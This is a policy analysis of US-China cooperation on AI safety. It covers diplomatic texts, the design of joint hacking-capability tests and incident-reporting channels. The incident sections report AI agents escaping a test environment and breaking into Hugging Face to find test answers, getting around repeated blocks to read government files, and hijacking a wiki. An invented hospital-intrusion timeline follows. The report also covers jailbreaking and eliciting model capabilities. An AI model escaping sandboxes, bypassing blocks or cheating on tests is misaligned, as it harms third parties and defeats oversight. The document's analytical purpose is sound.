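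Trump objected to giving a rival access and didn't complain that the two countries meant different things by safety. His objection plainly fits the explanation based on what a country gives up by cooperating, though he may have been speaking to voters rather than describing his negotiating position. His argument also implies that what a country gives up depends on who is ahead, so a government that thought it had fallen behind, or that the gap had closed, might judge a joint test differently.

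The sixth point on the Chinese list makes it harder to blame the rivalry alone. According to CCTV, American and Chinese drug enforcement agencies had recently worked together on several cases involving new psychoactive substances and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. The two militaries also agreed to keep cooperating in the search for the remains of missing American servicemen in China. So the two governments were doing joint operational work in 2026. A drug investigation may expose some police methods and informants, but it reveals little that would help the other country build a better AI model.

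### The Shenzhen understanding

The agreement on military AI that followed in November is the least documented of these cases. Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the presidents met, and neither government has published it in writing. The Chinese readout contained a promise of greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, and Washington had not yet released its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for the two countries to keep the technology under human control and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

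Bessent described the scope of the understanding in different ways, even within a single interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

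These three rules differ. A drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle would fall under the first, but probably not under the other two. An air campaign that an officer approves and software then runs for a week would satisfy the third, because a human took part in the launch, but arguably not the second. Neither "major" nor the human's role has been defined yet, and being "involved" is a weaker requirement than the "control" in the Lima statement, since an officer who confirms a list of targets he has had no time to read is still involved.

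The two governments were more specific in 2015, when they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. They may have been less specific about AI to leave themselves room. But an oral understanding is the kind most likely to hide a disagreement from the parties themselves, because they never had to agree on wording. Xi may have thought he was endorsing a general aim he had long supported, while Bessent may have understood it as a rule about launching operations. A short text published by both sides would show whether they had agreed on the same thing, without requiring either to disclose anything about its weapons.

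Bessent added that the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries. In the same interview he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A government can hold both positions as long as the principle does not require access. It would find a joint test of those models much harder to reconcile with keeping its lead.

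### What the two countries' own documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues compared what each country's officials and companies had written for domestic readers. They left out international declarations because governments may choose words for a summit that they would never use at home. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers released with new AI models. Researchers fluent in both languages marked 430 passages that dealt with a particular risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI policy documents. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed their disagreements.

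| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluation; adversarial testing |
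| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The overlap is at least moderate for seven of the eight risks, but for only seven of the twelve ways of governing them. This is roughly consistent with the two countries agreeing more about the risks than about how to address them. The comparison is crude because the categories differ in breadth, and "moderate" includes topics on which the researchers found important differences.

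Model evaluation is one of these. Both countries want standard tests, and both want developers to test models before and after release. But American documents concentrate on whether a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while Chinese evaluations focus more on politically sensitive content. The closest Chinese equivalent in the study was a test by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute. That test grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography in one broad class of illegal content.

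The two tests measure different things, even when both involve chemicals. The Chinese test checks whether a model produces forbidden text. American officials wanted to know how much more a model helps a would-be attacker than the internet does. A model that refuses to name a common poison but helps an expert solve a difficult production problem might pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

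A shared promise to test for dangerous capabilities could hide that gap, though Siddiqui and colleagues describe increasing convergence. A Chinese standards committee included chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed them from a later draft.

The researchers found a similar gap on outside audits. American documents treated them as desirable in themselves, while an Alibaba white paper treated them as an option for companies unable to do the work themselves. Both governments said they wanted international cooperation, but in terms so broad that the researchers couldn't tell whether the two agreed on anything.

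The study has several weaknesses as evidence about the two governments today. The researchers did not formally measure how often different people put the same passage in the same category (inter-coder reliability). The Chinese set includes 13 company documents and the American set only three. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, after the researchers had finished their analysis. They expect some continuity, such as on chip controls and technical standards, but acknowledge that the new administration avoids the language of "safety".

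Even a perfect comparison of documents might not predict which projects governments will agree on. By that measure, the most promising subjects in 2024 were transparency for users and the reliability of products. The two governments have since made statements about nuclear weapons and military AI, which the study did not cover as separate subjects. They have also agreed on a channel for serious incidents, where the overlap was at best moderate. They seem to have chosen these subjects because the danger was great, not because their policies were already similar.

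Similar policies may even reduce the need for a joint project. If both countries already require reliable products, their companies can agree on common tests through an international standards body, without a summit. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a similar approach for commercial product safety, which they keep separate from talks on national security. They also warn that the subjects where they found common ground may not be the ones where dialogue would be most valuable. There has been no joint project on any subject so far, so nobody can yet test whether more overlap in policy makes one more likely.

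### Principles that one side refused

If broad principles were always easy to agree on, both governments would sign nearly every general text on AI. They haven't.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Hague call to action on military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution led by the United States | Supported | Supported |
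| May 2024 | Seoul AI summit, ministerial statement | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| July 2024 | UN resolution led by China | Supported | Supported |
| September 2024 | Seoul *Blueprint for Action* on military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
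| February 2026 | New Delhi AI summit declaration | Endorsed, according to press reports | Endorsed, according to press reports |

Both governments backed only five of these nine texts, though that is a better record than they have on joint projects. While Biden was president, China stayed out of two texts and the United States stayed out of none. Under Trump, the United States has stayed out of two of the three texts.

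The three texts on military AI come from the same series of conferences, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), and the hosts asked for more each time. The first was a modest call to action, which China endorsed. The second set out more detailed expectations, including the passage on nuclear weapons, and China did not endorse it. The third had more concrete policies, and only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it. This supports the claim that agreement becomes harder as texts become more specific. But the American government also changed between the second and the third, so greater detail can't fully explain the third text's low support.

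The refusal in Paris is harder to explain by how detailed the text was. The statement called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable and committed its signatories to little, yet the United States and Britain both declined to sign it. Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to attack excessive regulation. The new administration objected on principle to wording that earlier American officials might have accepted as harmless.

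At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China did not join the ministerial statement, but Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, joined the companies' pledges, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. Those pledges were more specific than the ministers' statement, since companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. Zhipu's participation is not evidence that Beijing would accept the same commitments, because a company that wants foreign customers has its own reasons to sign.

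The two presidents also disagree about whether global AI rules should exist, which clearer definitions would not settle. In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes. Trump later rejected global rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

The United States may be objecting partly to the venue. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said in September that the United States was committed to dialogue on superintelligence, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A promise between two presidents creates no institution and gives other countries no vote. That would help explain how Trump could reject global rules and, within about a day, reach an understanding with Xi on military AI. An objection to the venue is less consistent with the New Delhi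 declaration, which Washington apparently still endorsed even though it had more than 80 signatories.

The claim that US and Chinese interests diverge only in the particulars is therefore too strong. It holds where both governments fear the same outcome, such as a machine starting a nuclear war, but on who should make rules for AI, each has stated a general position that the other rejects.

### Proposals that nobody announced

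The public record is also a poor sample of what officials have tried, because governments announce agreements but rarely disclose ideas that the other side turned down in informal talks. Fearon's warning about skewed evidence applies here too.

This could make projects seem harder to agree on than principles even if they are not. As a hypothetical example, suppose officials privately proposed twenty shared statements and two joint projects, and each proposal had a 25% chance of success. On average they would agree on five statements, and there would be a 56% chance (0.75 squared) that they agreed on no projects. An outsider who saw several statements and no projects might wrongly conclude that projects fail more often.

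If few projects have been proposed, that would still need an explanation. Officials might avoid proposing a joint test because they expect a refusal, in which case the project's difficulty has stopped it before anyone could reject it. Or they may be busy with trade and have nobody on the team who could design a test. Only the first reason supports the claim that projects are harder, because the second suggests just that the talks have involved the wrong people.

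The refusals to sign are skewed evidence in a different way. Conference hosts publish lists of supporters, so everyone can see which governments are missing, but nobody publishes a list of joint tests that one side suggested and the other declined. Failed principles are therefore more visible than failed projects, which makes principles look harder to agree on than they are. Officials may also have kept a small technical exchange quiet because critics at home would accuse them of helping a rival.

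## What would joint testing of AI models require?

Suppose the United States and China wanted to know whether a new AI model would help a criminal gang break into a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. This is a favourable subject for a joint test because gangs could carry out such an attack in either country. Officials and engineers would still have to choose the exact risk, write the tests, get access to the model, get it to perform at its full ability, score its performance, share the results and decide what to do about them.

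### Choosing the risk and writing the tests

"Helping to attack a hospital" is too vague to test. A model might explain how ransomware works, which many books already do, or it might find a weakness in a particular network, or carry out the whole intrusion by itself. The testers also have to decide how skilled the attackers are assumed to be, because a model that doesn't help experts could still help beginners do serious harm.

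A government's preferences at this stage can reveal its weaknesses. If its officials insist on testing attacks on ten-year-old medical scanners, the other side may guess that hospitals in the officials' country still use them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that estimating the cyber threat to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Testing attacks on an invented hospital avoids most of this problem, but the results are less informative about real hospitals.

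Cyberattacks would suit the American side as a first subject. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose starting with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Beijing may want to start with definitions. Before the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, argued in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a "major risk", because otherwise they could not coordinate later. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

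A test limited to non-state groups would still carry risks for both governments. American prosecutors have charged employees of private Chinese hacking companies with working for the Chinese state, and Beijing accuses American intelligence agencies of hacking Chinese institutions. A test of what a gang could do with a model also gives a rough idea of what a government contractor could do with it. Each government would like this information about the other's models but may not want to reveal it about its own.

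Engineers could build a simulated hospital network with reception computers, a records server and backups, plant security flaws in it, and see whether the model reached the records within a fixed time. They could also run an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt the intrusion with the model's help and others without it. The simulated network is cheaper and easier to reuse, but an uplift study comes closer to measuring what the gang would gain.

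Someone has to supply the software flaws used in a joint test. Intelligence services keep some flaws secret so they can exploit them, and neither government would put those into a shared test. Using publicly known flaws would reveal no secrets, but a model may have read about them during training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. Engineers could write new software with new flaws, but those tasks would become less useful as a test once developers train on them. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good numerical test of a dangerous ability can help someone trying to build that ability, because it shows whether they are making progress.

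### Getting access to the model

Testers could use the model as customers do, by sending requests and reading the answers. This measures the finished product, including its safeguards. But if the model refuses to help with the attack, testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability. A gang that found a way around the refusals might get much more help from it. Testers who want to measure ability need a version that doesn't refuse. They would learn most from access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and keep it.

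Even ordinary access to a model carries risks for both sides. The developer can read the test questions, and the testers can save the answers and use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* reports that the American government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. A test would probably need far fewer answers than a distillation campaign, but American officials would still have to explain why they had allowed Chinese testers to collect them.

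Access to AI models has become a sensitive issue. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. It instead offered access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help organizations strengthen their defences. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the programme had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

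In June the American government added its own restrictions, using export controls to limit foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against sensitive questions about hacking and biology. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. World Journal wrote in November that foreigners had regained access to both models after a few weeks, but there is no public sign that this included Chinese institutions.

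The refusal is limited evidence about joint testing, because the request came from a think tank rather than a government, and the think tank may have wanted Mythos for other purposes. But a joint test of the strongest American models might now need the US government's permission as well as the developer's. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models off the agenda. They cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea of such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

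### Drawing out its full ability

A model's score depends on how hard testers try to draw out its abilities, which is known as elicitation. They can give the model hacking tools, better instructions, more time or more attempts. Suppose a model breaks into the hospital's network on 5% of its attempts. With one attempt, testers will probably record a failure, but with twenty independent attempts they have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95 to the power 20).

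Neither number of attempts is obviously right. A gang could try twenty poorly monitored hospitals, but one failed attempt on a well-monitored hospital might raise the alarm. American and Chinese engineers could disagree about this in good faith. But each government might prefer its own country's models to look safe, which would give it a reason to test the other country's models harder.

Governments would also be especially reluctant to share good elicitation techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which developers have since built into some products. A technique that brings out a model's hacking ability in a test could be just as useful to an intelligence service. The two sides could keep their techniques private and report only their best scores, but an unexpectedly high score would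 reveal that one side had found a better technique.

### Scoring, sharing and acting on the results

Partial success is harder to score than clear success or failure, because a model that takes over the reception computers and then gets stuck has still done some of the gang's work.

Uplift studies leave more room for dispute. Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a task and half of them can use the model. Five of the 50 without it succeed, as do 15 of the 50 with it, so the model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. One government could call the model a minor help and the other a serious danger, both citing the same data. They could limit this problem by agreeing beforehand on what result would count as dangerous.

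The testers must then decide how much to share. A full record of a successful intrusion would help the other side check the score, but it might also show how to repeat the attack. An overall score reveals less, but the other side has to take it largely on trust.

The model might also discover a real flaw in software that hospitals use. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. American agencies decide case by case whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. Each government could reasonably worry that the other would exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it, so the two would need to agree on a rule for handling such discoveries before the test began.

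Finally, the governments have to agree on what consequences, if any, a bad result should have. MacCarthy and Schonander favour parallel action and would discuss restrictions on releasing models only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system, which would give test results more weight.

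Some prominent Chinese experts support standards but oppose a general slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong at which Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where safety standards coexist with innovation. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, said restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. A model that followed a gang's instructions to help attack a hospital might do neither, so Gao's criterion could fail to cover the danger that the test had found.

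### Where the risks of cooperation seem lowest

Model evaluation is only one kind of technical work the two countries could do together. Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Advances abilities worldwide | Advances a rival's abilities | Exposes sensitive information | Offers opportunities for harm |
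|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. It is a good candidate for cooperation because the two sides can limit what they reveal by agreeing in advance which claims to check. For instance, confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data reveals less than finding out what data it used. The risks rise if inspectors visit a data centre, where they may learn about its equipment and security, or if one side secretly builds a way to fake compliance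 into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such tricks.

Protocols are written procedures and standards that mostly record what both sides already know. Engineers can write one without access to a model. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

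Infrastructure, which covers shared tools and computers, scores worse because people can use it for other purposes, including building more capable models. Evaluations can require specialist knowledge of weapons or hacking, and testing a rival's model may require privileged access to it.

Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, without measuring how much information past projects had leaked or how much any project had helped a rival. They also did not weigh the benefits, so a protocol may rate as safe partly because it achieves little. The ratings predate Mythos, and good techniques for eliciting a model's hacking abilities are probably worth more now than in 2025.

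The categories are also broad. A test of whether models invent facts counts as an evaluation but involves few secrets, while a detailed protocol for protecting military networks might involve many. The hospital test combines several of the areas. The governments could, at little risk, agree on a protocol for building the invented network and counting attempts, and stop before either had to give the other access to a model.

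### Joint tests among friendly governments

Friendly governments have already tried joint testing. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had the same ten members in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a member, and MacCarthy and Schonander call its exclusion unfortunate.

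For the network's first exercise, experts led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. Its weights were already public, so nobody had to negotiate access. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. The testers used software that the British and Singaporean institutes had developed. They found that the results could change with small differences in method and with techniques for making a model run more efficiently.

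A second exercise, in early 2025, compared the safeguards of two models in ten languages. The participants found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and that AI graders disagreed with human graders often enough that people needed to check the scores. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, so the network could test models in Chinese without China's participation.

The third exercise covered AI agents, including their use in fraud and cyberattacks. Its report focuses on problems of method rather than on how the models performed. It lists participants from all ten members except the United States.

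A separate American and British test is closer to the hospital example. In December 2024 the two countries' institutes published results for OpenAI's o1, which they had examined before its release. o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. But it solved 36% of the British institute's "apprentice" level challenges, compared with 46% for the best of the other models.

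The two institutes used different challenges, which could easily explain the difference in their results. They were allies, so they could discuss it without suspecting each other of cheating. If American and Chinese testers got results like these for an American model, each side might accuse the other of choosing challenges to suit itself.

The American and British institutes also kept their test sets separate, even though Bucknall and colleagues used their work together as the example of collaboration rather than coordination. Friendly governments apparently saw no need to agree on every task before working together. A first American and Chinese test could also use separate test sets. Like the network, it could start with a model that anyone can download and a subject that involves few secrets.

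### Designs that reveal less

The least revealing option is to exchange methods without results. American and Chinese engineers could explain how they build a simulated hospital computer network and decide how many attempts a model gets to break in, without saying whether any model had succeeded. MacCarthy and Schonander would include red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and measures that keep a model under control after release. The weakness is that neither government would know whether the other used what it had learned.

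The governments would learn more if each tested its own country's models on an agreed set of tasks and reported the scores. But a developer could train its model to refuse the requests in those tasks and few others, or the testers could make little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Keeping some tasks secret until the day of the test would help with the first problem.

To address the second problem, both sides could begin by testing the same downloadable model. If the Americans reported that it broke into the hospital on 40% of attempts and the Chinese reported 15%, the gap would have to come from their methods or from chance. They could then look for the cause before testing anything more sensitive. This would show whether each side's testers knew how to do the work, though a government could still try less hard later with its own country's models.

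A third country could also host the test. Singapore would be a plausible choice, since it led much of the network's work and can test in both English and Mandarin. Each developer might load its model onto sealed computers, each government would add its questions, and only the scores would come out. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials that suggest testers can keep their questions private in this way. But the host would have to resist two of the world's most capable intelligence services, and an American developer would probably need permission to send its best model's weights abroad. The host could instead query the model remotely, which would avoid moving the weights, but the developer could then see the questions unless the system concealed them.

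California State Senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first while federal cooperation remained slow. Many leading American developers have their headquarters in California, but the state couldn't waive federal export controls.

The last option needs no agreement, because one country can test the other's open-weight models without its help. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open-weight. In September 2025, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, downloaded several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them on its own servers. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested.

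The other side learns almost nothing from this kind of test unless the testers publish their findings. The test also does little to build trust. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, so Chinese developers had little reason to treat them as neutral safety advice.

Chinese testers can't download the strongest American models, because the developers keep the weights closed. They can download weaker American models, and they have sometimes tested closed ones through commercial APIs. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of American and Chinese models for cyberattacks and other dangers. But a developer can cut off API access and normally offers only the version with safeguards.

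Reciprocal access would therefore favor Beijing, which would gain access to American models it can't otherwise examine, while Washington would gain access to Chinese models it can mostly download already. But American officials can't learn much about unreleased Chinese models, or about how Chinese companies test them, by downloading released ones, and once a model is public, its developer can't recall the copies. An exchange of information about pre-release testing could give Washington some of what it lacks without opening an American model.

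Open weights also change the hospital test, because a gang that downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Testers therefore have to examine the model without them. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that the two countries could work on together. But they warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict such models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and they note that Washington encourages open models too.

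### The exchange that Bessent announced

In a speech at the National Committee on United States–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent proposed exchanging best practices for testing models before release. This is the closest that either government has publicly come to cooperation on testing. He also mentioned practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. World Journal notes that he did not commit to limiting the technology's development.

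China's position is less clear. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) described Bessent's proposal as an exchange of testing standards for large models. Its account of a speech at the same dinner by China's ambassador, Xie Feng, mentions cooperation on trade, technology and culture but not testing. World Journal quotes Xie as saying that improving AI governance requires efforts from both countries, which is compatible with the proposal but isn't an acceptance of it.

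Bessent's wording wouldn't require either side to test a particular model, share a score or delay a release. Neither government has published a list of risks to cover. Companies do much of the testing before release, but it is unclear whether they would take part.

The choice of participants could matter as much as the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander write that at the 2024 Geneva talks, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. They recommend sending both senior officials and technical experts. Trade negotiators lead the current talks on both sides, and there is no public sign that either government has named the engineers who would compare methods.

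## What would sharing AI incidents require?

Unlike a joint test, an accident can't be postponed until both governments are ready for it. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Washington and Beijing would have to work out what had happened and what to tell each other while doctors still couldn't open their patients' records.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 needs a communication line and a procedure for using it. The two governments already have embassies, telephones and a military hotline, so the procedure is the harder part, and they have published almost none of it.

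### What the two governments have to settle

The fullest public description comes from Bessent, who said in November that the countries were setting up a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials would have to settle at least eight questions before anyone could use this channel.

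| Question | Public by early December 2026 | A possible minimum (not an official proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", with no definition | An AI system from one country enters or disrupts a computer system in the other without permission |
| How severe must it be? | "Serious", in Bessent's description | Any effect on hospitals, power, water, banking or the military |
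| Must companies report to their own government? | No duty tied to the channel | Yes, within hours of learning of it |
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing | Duty officers at all hours, with engineers on call |
| What does the sender disclose? | Nothing | When it happened, which system, and whether it has stopped |
| How does the receiver know the message is genuine? | Nothing | Codes exchanged in advance |
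| What reply does the receiver owe? | Nothing | An immediate acknowledgement |
| May the receiver use the message against the sender? | Nothing | No publication for a fixed period |

Officials may have settled some of these questions privately. But before the channel could work, companies would need to know at least the definition of an incident, the threshold for reporting one, and their own duties, so keeping those secret would be a problem.

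The definition of an AI incident determines which officials in each country would have to take part. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in comments carried by The Straits Times whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Police and intelligence officers would handle the theft, while central banks would handle a market crash.

Bessent's description also leaves two gaps. It covers incidents involving the notifying country's own models, so it is unclear whether Beijing would have to send a warning if a gang in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American bank. Beijing might not know about the attack. The second gap is that he mentioned only notifications, and not a way for governments to ask each other questions. A government whose hospital has just lost its records may want to ask about it before anyone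 abroad has noticed a problem.

Experts disagree about which AI incidents the two countries would share. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Australian case, according to the AI Incident Database, a public archive, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got around repeated blocks in June 2026, read non-public files in a government Medicare portal and wrote files to an internal server. Nobody is known to have lost personal data. If the portal had been Chinese, the incident would have required a notice under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

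A low threshold would produce more warnings, but officials might stop taking them seriously. The public incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes a four-hour failure of file uploads in ChatGPT (OECD, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage*, 2026). Including it does no harm in a research archive, but it would be a poor reason to send Beijing an urgent warning.

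Triolo said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Parts of such systems exist. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definitions focus on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify, and developers report to the state rather than the federal government. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. These rules mainly cover the network that is damaged, so it is less clear what a Chinese laboratory would have to report if its agent did damage abroad.

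### How long discovery took in 2026

Even a strict reporting law can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when its agents escaped from the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

The agents moved much faster than the people investigating them. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents had full control of a computer outside OpenAI about an hour and a half later. They entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

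Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords and keys it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realized that its agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

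For about nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have used a hotline to warn Beijing during that time. The two companies found the link by comparing what each had seen, which is a reason to let governments use the hotline to ask questions.

OpenAI took longer to report the Australian intrusion, which the AI Incident Database dates to 18 June. The company learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 10 to 40 days between OpenAI learning of the intrusion and reporting it. Detecting intrusions sooner would take better monitoring, which OpenAI (2026) promised in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, along with a more centralized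 process for responding to incidents.

A third case suggests that companies can also withhold what they know. OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about the hijacking for weeks.

All three cases involve one American company and came to light because someone noticed them. Other laboratories may be quicker, or may have had incidents that nobody has found. No comparable public record exists for Chinese laboratories.

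### A hospital, hour by hour

The following timetable is invented, and it assumes that incidents are discovered faster than in 2026. An AI agent from an American laboratory gets into a Chinese hospital's records system.

| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | During a hacking test, an agent finds a way onto the internet. Nobody notices. | |
| 2 | The agent takes over a rented computer outside the laboratory. | |
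| 6 | | The agent uses a leaked password to enter the hospital's records server. |
| 8 | | Doctors lose access to records. Staff switch to paper and report the failure. |
| 14 | Engineers see unusual network traffic and suspect a fault. | Investigators trace the intrusion to the rented computer. Beijing learns of the case. |
| 20 | Engineers discover that an agent has been online and shut it down. | The intrusion stops. Nobody knows why. |
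| 26 | Engineers find the hospital's address in the logs. | |
| 32 | The company tells the government. | Officials consider whether the United States is responsible. |
| 38 | Washington notifies Beijing. | |

By hour 26, the laboratory knows enough to share. Its engineers know that their agent entered a Chinese hospital's systems and that they have shut it down. They don't yet know how it escaped, whether it copied any records or whether a patient has come to harm. A government that waited for those answers could be delayed by weeks. OpenAI's technical report, for example, appeared more than six weeks after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

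A cautious US government might send a warning at hour 20, before anyone knows which systems the agent reached. That would help Chinese officials if they already had an unexplained intrusion. But if agents often escaped and seldom did damage abroad, Washington would be admitting to many failures that Beijing would otherwise not have known about.

In the timetable, the notice goes out twelve hours after the laboratory knows enough. The company's lawyers may worry about lawsuits from the hospital and questions at home. After OpenAI answered a congressman's letter about its July incidents, Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and said it revealed "significant security errors". A member of Congress has good reason to press a company on this, but the exchange also gives the next company a reason to say less.

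The government has its own reasons to wait. Before assuring Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, American officials would want to confirm that none of their intelligence agencies was in the same network. They might also fear that Beijing would publish the notice, or use it to argue that American companies can't control their models. If the presidents were due to meet that week, someone would probably suggest delaying the notice until afterwards.

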